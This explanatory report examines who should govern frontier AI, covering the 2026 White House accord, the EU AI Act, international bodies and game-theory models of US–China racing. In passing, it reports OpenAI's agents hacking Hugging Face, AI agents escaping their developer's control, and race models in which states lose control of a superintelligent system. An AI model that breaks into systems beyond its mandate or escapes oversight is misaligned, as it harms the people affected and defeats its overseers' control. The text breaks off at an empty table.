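# Who should govern artificial intelligence? International institutions and the race between nations

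## The question, and who makes the rules for AI today

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means making, monitoring and enforcing rules for AI across borders without a world government. States, companies and international organisations all take part, and they disagree about which of them should have the final say. Much of the public argument is instead about which country will build the strongest systems. In July 2026, the American political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* that the debate over whether the United States or China will lead overshadows the more important question of who will govern a technology that advances faster than governments can regulate it.

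Bremmer argues that startups already widely use Chinese models because these cost less and increasingly compete with American ones. If Washington alone imposes rules, users can switch to models that its rules do not reach. He therefore thinks oversight has to extend beyond Washington and its allies: "It can't just be the tech companies. It can't just be the US government." He compares AI to nuclear weapons and financial crises, which also forced countries to work together, and he wants governments to monitor AI, warn each other of threats and prevent harmful uses. He had made the case earlier in an essay with Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the company Inflection AI, and he warned in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it’s too late?* that governments may never get this right if they do not do so soon.

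"Govern" covers several jobs, though, and people who agree with Bremmer may have different ones in mind. Somebody has to write the rules, somebody has to check whether people comply (specialists call this verification when outsiders do it), and somebody needs the power to compel those who refuse. With buildings, a city council writes the code, an inspector visits the site, and a court can order the owner to demolish the building. For AI, different parties do these jobs in different countries, and in some places nobody enforces the rules.

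Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Only a few companies build them, partly because training takes so much computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the largest runs take well over 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros). The distinction between binding laws and voluntary commitments matters throughout this report. A regulator or court can act against whoever breaks a binding law, whereas a voluntary commitment depends on reputation and goodwill, and the party that made it can drop it.

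### Companies

The firms that build frontier AI make most of the decisions about it. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts this with the early internet, which grew out of a US Defense Department project and publicly funded universities. The state could steer the internet because it had designed the base layer. Private firms built the base layer of AI with private money, and nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry. Governments have therefore lost influence over the technology and lost track of where it is going. Kim adds that the firms do not fully understand their own systems either, which weakens any claim that they can be left to govern AI because they know it best.

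Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety policy that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what precautions they will take if a model has them. Each company writes its own rules, runs the tests and decides how to act on the results. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to partners it chose, such as banks and large technology firms, and added 150 more organisations in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns.

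So companies do sometimes restrain themselves, and doing so can cost them sales. But a company that holds a model back one month may decide otherwise the next, and outsiders may learn of it late. In 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to New York Times reporting summarised in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months earlier, and the company ignored them.

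### The US government and the September 2026 accord

Washington has so far asked AI companies to cooperate and ordered very little. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for examining frontier models. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues explain in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the government gets up to 30 days to review a model before its public release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went over its evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August, but then declined to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates protested that such a federal review has to be public. While the framework is secret, nobody outside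 the process can tell what standard a model has to meet.

On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted more than thirty technology executives and investors for lunch at the White House, where he and executives of six companies signed a one-page agreement that he likened to a constitution. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The companies largely wrote the rules for themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape it.

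The text of the deal is fewer than 400 words long, as AFP noted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promise to have "robust internal controls", including for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical threats. They will also try to keep their models from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways". An independent external auditor will assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board will examine the reports. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The last paragraph of the deal leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time".

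Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it is not binding in any other way. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had in effect agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply. But he thought a company could not simply ignore a public code while calls for regulation are growing louder.

Since then the accord has gained a supervisor of sorts and a timetable. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force soon told the companies to report incidents of rogue behaviour by their systems, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.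 In December the six signatories agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would have an internal team that monitors safety, an external auditor under contract and a published timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they also aim to have held a board-level review. The pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, as companies do in finance, but financial auditors have legal backing.

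Illinois is pursuing much the same goal through law. Its legislature passed S.B. 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the consultancy ML Strategies describes as the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models. The Washington text also calls for an outside auditor, but companies have only promised to comply. Congress has not passed a federal law on the subject, and Trump opposes one.

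### The European Union

The European Union has come closest to giving all three jobs to a single authority. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, regulates "high-risk" uses of AI and, separately, general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must test such a model for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

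These duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. This gives the EU leverage over American and Chinese firms that want European customers. The EU has much less leverage over a developer with no office, assets or sales in Europe, and a developer that dislikes the terms can stay out of that market.

### International bodies

Beyond the EU, international organisations mostly give advice. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists the main efforts, including recommendations on AI ethics from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The UNESCO recommendation, which its member states adopted in 2021, covers issues from privacy to the environment, but UNESCO cannot make governments or companies follow it. The UN General Assembly's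 additions include a scientific panel that assesses evidence but has no power to regulate.

One treaty goes further by binding the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened this framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. But the convention leaves those states wide discretion over how they apply it to private companies, and it provides for no international inspectors. It changes little for an AI developer until a national parliament acts.

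### Where national authority stops

DeepSeek R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025, helps show how far each government's power extends. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run the model without any contact with DeepSeek, and train it further, including to remove its safeguards.

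Suppose a firm in Brazil does this and sells the result as an online service to customers in Kenya. China could have forbidden the release and can forbid the next one, but it cannot recall the copies. Brazil can regulate the firm, which is on its soil, but it cannot inspect how DeepSeek trained the model and had no chance to demand tests beforehand. Kenya can block the service or act against local resellers, and it knows even less about the model. The United States has no part in the transaction, though it leads the field. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to control, because the developer can cut off a user and the developer's home government can order it to.

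This supports a narrower version of Bremmer's claim that one country's rules fail. A government keeps a good deal of control over how people use AI within its borders. Kim compares this to genetically modified crops in the 1990s, when governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to prove that they were safe, without trying to match the biotechnology firms' research. Kim thinks governments could set similar terms for AI in public services, hiring or credit. Those terms would not control how a foreign company trains its models, or protect a country from someone abroad who uses a downloaded model to attack its computer networks.

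### Four candidate answers

If national rules leave that gap, who should fill it? Proposals differ in detail, but they come down to four candidates.

For now, the companies make the rules. The case for leaving this to them rests mostly on their competence. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued the opposing view the same week. He said that competition drives developers to make unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences, so only liability and regulation will reduce the risk.

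A second possibility is that the leading states, in practice the United States and China, settle the rules between them. Money and talent are concentrated there. In early 2025, Kerry and colleagues cited an estimate that total AI investment was $763 billion in the United States and $97 billion in China, compared with $46 billion in France and Germany combined. They argue that no wider consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree. But agreement is hard to reach. Bremmer said in February 2026, in a clip from GZERO Media (2026), that there was "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI. If they did agree, every other country would be subject to rules it had no part in writing.

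A coalition of willing states could start making rules on its own. On 21 September 2026, more than twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration calling for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. Many such countries are middle powers, states other than the United States and China that have real capacity and influence. Like-minded governments can usually agree on more than a universal body can, and together they make up a large market. But the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign the declaration, and most of the models it covers are built by companies outside the signatory countries.

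The last option is a body open to all states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for one like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects for nuclear material being diverted to weapons. So have three founders of OpenAI, including Greg Brockman, who signed the September accord on the company's behalf. Such a body could in principle cover the Chinese developer, the Brazilian firm and the Kenyan customers. But the US government rejects global governance of AI, and Kerry and colleagues expect countries to agree on less as more of them join.

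Some people regard any central authority over AI as premature and prefer what scholars call a regime complex, in which several bodies and agreements overlap with no single authority above them. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and runs on standards from a loose set of organisations. If one forum stalls, another can carry on, and governments can find out by trial which arrangements work. This is a serious argument for having many bodies write the rules, and perhaps check compliance. It is a much weaker argument when it comes to enforcement, because a developer can ignore several bodies as easily as one if none has power over it.

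## Why competing states put off common rules

An international body can enforce rules on AI developers only if the governments that host those developers let it. For frontier AI, that mostly means the United States and China, and each worries what the other would do while its own companies followed the rules. The usual term for this pressure is race dynamics, in which rivals move faster and accept more risk because each fears the other will get ahead.

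If officials in one country believe that a lead in frontier AI will bring a lasting military or economic advantage, any rule that might slow their own companies looks like a security risk, so they refuse binding terms or agree only to vague ones. Their government then has little reason to hire inspectors, pay for research on how to check compliance, or assign diplomats to the subject. Without inspectors or a record of kept promises, officials in the rival country have no reason to believe that the first country would hold back if they did. They press ahead too, which confirms the first country's fear. Researchers at Chatham House, a think tank in London, think this kind of competition between two powers has stalled talks on global AI governance and is keeping new institutions from forming.

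*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the intensity of the rivalry. If both states are at 10 and ψ is 1, each has a security of 0. If one pauses while the other climbs to 12, the security of the one that paused falls to −2, although nobody has attacked it. If both stop at 10 or both climb to 12, security stays at 0, so two such rivals could slow down together without losing security against each other, but it is difficult to get both to do so.

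### A two-state example

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to accept limits on their frontier AI. For each outcome, the first number is how good it is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B restrained | B unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrained** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A unrestrained** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A gains one point by dropping its restraint, whatever state B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is restrained, and 1 instead of 0 if B is not. B reasons the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both end up with 1 when they could each have had 3. A promise does not help, because each state would do better by breaking it, even if it were sure the other would keep its word.

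Enforcement can deter cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and a state that is caught loses F points. Cheating on a restrained partner then brings 4 − pF points on average, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement, so cheating is the worse choice once pF exceeds 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty must exceed 2 points. If they catch one case in ten, it must exceed 10, which is more than any payoff in the table. The value of p depends on what inspectors can detect, which is largely a technical matter. The size of F depends on politics, and it may be small for a superpower, since no court can fine the United States or China and collect the money. Other states would have to impose the penalty, for instance by cutting trade or ending the agreement itself.

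The 4 could instead be a 2 if a state that develops AI without limits runs a serious risk of harming itself, so that winning alone is worth less than a shared, slower pace. Mutual restraint is then the best outcome for both states, and neither would gain by dropping restraint while the other holds back. But a state that holds back alone still gets 0, and it would get 1 if it stopped. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which both states hold back and one in which neither does.

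Which outcome the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 3q to A on average, and going without limits is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is the better choice once q exceeds one half. The obstacle is now a lack of trust, so the inspectors' job is to reassure each side about the other, and they may not need a penalty.

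### Which game are the states playing?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a table close to the first one to represent the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They then lower the payoff for two racing states from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for precautions. They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. They conclude that, with these payoffs, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

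That is right only in a narrow sense. A state that is certain its rival will hold back now gains nothing by racing, but if it has any doubt, racing is still better on average, because against a racing rival it brings 1 and restraint brings 0. The lone racer's payoff has to fall below 3 before trust in the rival can make restraint the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a catastrophe might be worse than a rival's victory, which would lower that payoff further.

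In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for two states to pause rather than race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In their model, a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which harms both sides. They measure that harm relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

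When two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their choices depend on how much harm a disaster would do. By the formulas in the paper, both race if that harm is below about 1.6 on the model's scale, and both pause, whatever the other does, if it is above about 8.9. In between, they face the trust problem, because each does better to pause only if the other pauses. If uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less sure to bring a win. Roussel and colleagues find that the incentive to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. They also argue that governments increasingly see the risk as serious, though two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

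### What rivals know about each other

Researchers still build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

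Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

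| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and having fewer teams does too in most cases. Surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities makes it more dangerous. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader is 30 per cent safe. A team that cannot see how close its rivals are has less reason to trim its precautions so closely. However, if enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

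This seems to weaken the case for international inspectors, who would tell rivals more about each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which the players can react. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only once the leading firm's capability overtakes safety, and the risk then grows with the gap between the two. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety to catch up, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate levels either pattern can hold, much as in the trust version of the two-state example.

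If racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and pacing would raise them by 5 per cent, then by a rough calculation the two firms together do better by pacing once racing carries a danger of about 5 per cent a year. Each may still be tempted to move first, and secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's model is about firms, but they think its results might also apply to the United States and China.

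The two results differ because each team in the 2013 model sets its safety level only once, so it can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to trade for speed. In the newer model, a firm can see its rival speed up and respond, and the prospect of that response helps restrain both. This suggests that what inspectors report, and how quickly, matters. Quick evidence that a rival has broken a limit helps sustain an agreement, but a detailed ranking of who is ahead could make things worse if no agreement is in place.

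### Close races and frustrated laggards

In Armstrong's and Roussel's models, a close race is especially dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show that the danger of a close race depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the trailing one is. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

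If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits. The danger rises when it catches up, because its chance of winning is then good enough to justify taking risks. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the danger is greater before it catches up. The laggard deploys technology it barely understands because it sees little other chance of winning, then becomes more careful once it draws level and can get the same performance with less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a race in which runners who are neck and neck have less reason to cheat than one who is slightly behind and has no other way to win.

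They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example where enmity between the states is fairly low, both deploy their most powerful technology at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Slightly above that level, the state that is behind holds back, and above about 20 per cent the leader does too. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because states would start using technology they had left alone. Larger improvements do reduce the danger. This is a reason for agreements on sharing safety research to limit what states deploy as well.

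### What the models leave out

None of these papers measures the payoffs. They assume values or ranges for them and work out what follows, so the models are better at showing what an agreement depends on than at predicting whether states will reach one.

The models also treat a state or firm as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces elections and may make short-term choices that harm the country in the long run. A government that relies on private developers may also not know exactly what it is promising to restrain. In most of the models the race ends when somebody wins, although in reality a loser could carry on and build a dangerous system later. In Roussel's model, a state that "pauses" can still win, so a pause is closer to careful development than to a halt.

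The most serious omission, I think most readers of the diplomacy would agree, is disagreement about the danger itself.

In the simplest game-theory models of the race, both governments know the same risk and weigh it the same way. But if one government thinks a catastrophe is likely and the other thinks it is a fantasy, the second will race no matter how well the first understands the game.

"Restraint" also covers very different kinds of rules. A limit on the size of training runs could make a country lose its lead. A duty to warn other governments when an AI agent escapes its developer's control would be much less of a disadvantage, so states have less reason to cheat and a modest penalty may be enough to deter them. The two-state example explains why states delay limits on training much better than it explains why they delay a duty to warn.

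### The case for putting leadership first

The Trump administration concluded from the rivalry that the United States should try to win it, partly by regulating companies less. The full title of its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with "Winning the Race", and the first part calls for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". The case for this approach is stronger than its critics sometimes admit.

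One argument for delay is that whoever leads in AI gets to write many of the rules without a treaty, because companies and researchers build on the best available models and adopt the formats, safety tests and habits that come with them. The plan's drafters expected freely downloadable models to become global standards in some fields, and they saw "geostrategic value" in ensuring that the leading ones were American. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an executive order from the same month aimed to spread American technology, standards and governance models around the world. On this view, a government that slows down to negotiate gives up the influence it needs to shape the outcome.

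States also put off common rules because they fear that others will cheat. The worst outcome for a state is to keep a treaty that its rival evades. Critics of a moratorium point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. If AGI would let its owner overpower everyone else, as many advocates of racing believe, the consequences of a single undetected violation could be irreversible. The advocates whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss fear above all that an authoritarian government would use such power to entrench itself permanently.

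A global body might also do harm, because governments that censor their citizens would have seats on it and could cite safety to demand control over what AI systems may say. The Trump administration's AI plan directs American officials to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* reports that it also calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

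Finally, if advanced AI can speed up medical research, delaying it while states negotiate will mean that people die who might have lived. Delay may also hold back safety work, since researchers learn most from studying the most capable systems and increasingly hope to use them as research assistants.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made several of these points to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. He rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He warned that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and raises the danger that governments will use AI "for tyranny and conquest" (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). He also dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation.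 He rejected global governance of AI again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

### Replies

The race models partly support the leadership argument. In the 2013 model, a leader with a big lead takes more precautions, so a country that was far enough ahead would have room to be careful. But such a lead is hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, while keeping out a determined foreign state requires the fifth. A rival can steal a model, train its own system on the model's outputs, or sabotage the data centre. A small lead brings the leader little safety and may provoke a capable rival to take more risks.

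If the leader writes the rules alone, the country they most need to cover may also reject them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. China has similar reason to be suspicious if American standards come bundled with American products.

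States are right to worry about cheating, but that is a reason to build verification, not to give up on agreement. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the same Security Council meeting that agreements have to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The worry about censorship is a reason to give inspectors a narrow mandate. They can check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon without having any say over the political views in its answers.

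Even so, neither government currently has much reason to accept enforceable terms. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chinese officials speak in favour of global rules, and PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* describes a Chinese plan for a consensus-based framework anchored in the UN. But that plan also calls for "respect for national sovereignty", and a government can easily support consensus when no one is asking to inspect its data centres.

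Each side's position gives the other an excuse to put off common rules. American officials can argue that China's secrecy would make a treaty worthless, while Chinese officials can argue that Washington's rejection of global governance shows inspections would serve only American interests. Chatham House expects durable rules to emerge, if at all, after a crisis has made inaction worse than coordination. That is plausible, though the two governments discussed AI in 2026 without waiting for a crisis.

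### Is it an arms race?

Most of the scholars in Hatz's review would not call AI competition as a whole an arms race. Unlike a weapon, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Two countries can both benefit from using AI to design drugs, but not from aiming missiles at each other. These scholars accept, however, that an arms race in military uses of AI could be part of the wider competition.

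In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum went further and denied that a race to AGI was under way. They argued that governments were putting relatively little money into cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were giving away many frontier models. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was pursuing such a race. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published two months later, the editors assumed that leading AI powers were racing and expected the race to intensify.

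This dispute is partly about words. Companies and countries clearly compete, but whether they are racing to AGI depends on their aims, which outsiders can only infer. Still, calling this competition a race can do damage if officials believe it. In the trust version of the example, each state holds back only if it thinks the other probably will. An American official who hears every day that China is in an all-out race will doubt that China will hold back, and a Chinese official who reads an American plan with "Winning the Race" in its title will have the same doubt about the United States. Both countries could then end up in a race that neither originally wanted.

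### Deterrence instead of institutions

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without a treaty or any common institution. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, others would disable the project, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try. In the two-state example, the threat would serve as the penalty F.

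Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence as a way to buy time but doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same work without huge, visible data centres. As companies improve their defences, sabotage may stop working, and missiles would then be the only threat left. Deterrence also requires every important player to understand what the limits are and to believe that others will enforce them.

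It also needs the other half of the formula, p, because a state has to know what its rival is building before it can threaten to stop it. A mistake about p is far more dangerous when F is a missile strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its opponent is training a record-breaking system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work, and considers firing on it. Inspectors whom both sides trusted could tell that government it was wrong.

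## How neglected the question is

Nobody has such inspectors for AI, and Bremmer would say that is partly because the contest over who leads in AI overshadows the question of who governs it. Neglect could mean that people hardly discuss the question, that they discuss it but spend very little on it, or that they discuss and fund it but give nobody the power to act. Each kind of neglect leaves different evidence, and that evidence supports his claim more strongly for some kinds than for others.

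### Attention

Politicians of both parties in Washington describe AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing where the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* argues that the race framing, once a sporadic talking point, is now an established position that industry and security officials use to resist regulation. Some people in Washington disagree with the framing, including Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney quoted in Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026), who called it "incomplete".

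Quotations like these show that race talk is common, but showing that it crowds out talk of governance would take a count of both in the same texts over several years. CSET's *Contending Frames*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, comes fairly close. The researchers had already labelled 10,000 news articles by hand to study how journalists describe AI as a competition. They then wrote search queries to track that frame and others, such as an "economic gold rush", through American news from 2012 to 2020. But the count stops two years before the release of ChatGPT, when public interest in AI jumped. Most other studies of press coverage also stop before then, and they rely heavily on British and American quality newspapers.

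World leaders at the United Nations talk about AI differently. The Digital Watch Observatory, which follows digital policy, found that 39 speeches in the General Assembly's 2023 debate mentioned AI, a sharp rise on the year before, although digital subjects of every kind made up only 2.5 per cent of the text. In its summary of the 2025 debate's opening day, *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA80*, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan wanted every country to be able to use and develop AI, Brazil backed multilateral governance, and hardly anyone talked about which country was ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that almost no one outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the race story. Bremmer's claim therefore describes the American debate better than the world's.

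### A thousand documents

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) goes further, arguing that much international governance already exists and that Western policymakers overlook it. He and his colleagues at the University of Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents on AI, which he says came from nine major international bodies, though he names eight.

The documents come from two studies. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024) analysed 714 documents dating from 2016 to March 2024: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the UN. The team later decided that this selection was too centred on the West, so *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) added 327 documents and press releases from forums with mainly non-Western members: the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Asia-Pacific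 trade forum APEC and the G20 group of large economies. In both studies, a language model helped to label the themes, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand and mapped how the themes were connected.

Turobov says the team repeatedly found international bodies pursuing the same goals, including accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers whose jobs change. The usual account had led the team to expect a split along the lines of the US–China rivalry. The bodies did differ over how to achieve these goals. On transparency, for example, APEC wants officials to decide whether an AI-assisted decision is appropriate before anyone uses the system, ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local culture. Turobov calls this functional equivalence, meaning that rules that look quite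 different can give people the same protection. If he is right, governments can cooperate without first adopting identical laws.

Turobov accepts that the United States and China compete, but he complains that even careful analysts, who notice that the United States prizes computing power and China prizes wide use, still picture a game with two players. This makes ASEAN look indecisive, because it works with the United States on technical standards, engages with China's governance initiative and builds skills with India. Turobov thinks ASEAN's approach is a deliberate strategy, and that whoever hosts the talks gains influence over the agenda.

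This counts against the claim of neglect, since governments that produce a thousand documents on a subject are not ignoring it, but it counts for less with frontier AI. The ten themes that the African Union, ASEAN, APEC and the G20 share include gender equality, education, work and climate policy, but not the danger posed by the most capable models. Two governments can agree that AI should help farmers and still have no common view on whether a company may release a model that helps people break into computer networks.

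The agreement may also be less independent than Turobov suggests. He argues that it will last because the institutions reached it separately. But the United States belongs to six of the eight bodies, and Turobov notes that the G20 endorsed the OECD's AI principles. Some of what he calls convergence is probably the same governments repeating themselves, or one forum borrowing from another. The project also set out to challenge the story of an AI arms race, and its documents stop in 2024, before the Trump administration made winning the race official policy.

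### What the public wants

Ordinary people seem to want international rules. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between late 2024 and early 2025. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. When asked who should regulate it, about three quarters favoured international laws and roughly seven in ten favoured regulation by their own government. These shares total well over 100 per cent, so many people wanted both.

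That support is broad but may not be deep. Respondents can approve of international law in general without giving anything up. They might answer differently if asked about foreign inspectors entering data centres in their country, or about their own companies having to wait while a rival country's did not. Someone who approves of several kinds of regulator also hasn't said which should prevail when the regulators disagree. Still, the result suggests that a government proposing international rules would not start with the public against it.

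### Money and staff

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) has 40 members who assess evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate.

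The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does part of the staff work. The table compares its planned budget with the UN's whole regular budget and with what four companies expect to spend on data centres, chips and other capital goods in 2026. The office's planned budget comes from *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, 2024), and the companies' expected spending comes from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

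| | 2026 (US dollars) |
|---|---|
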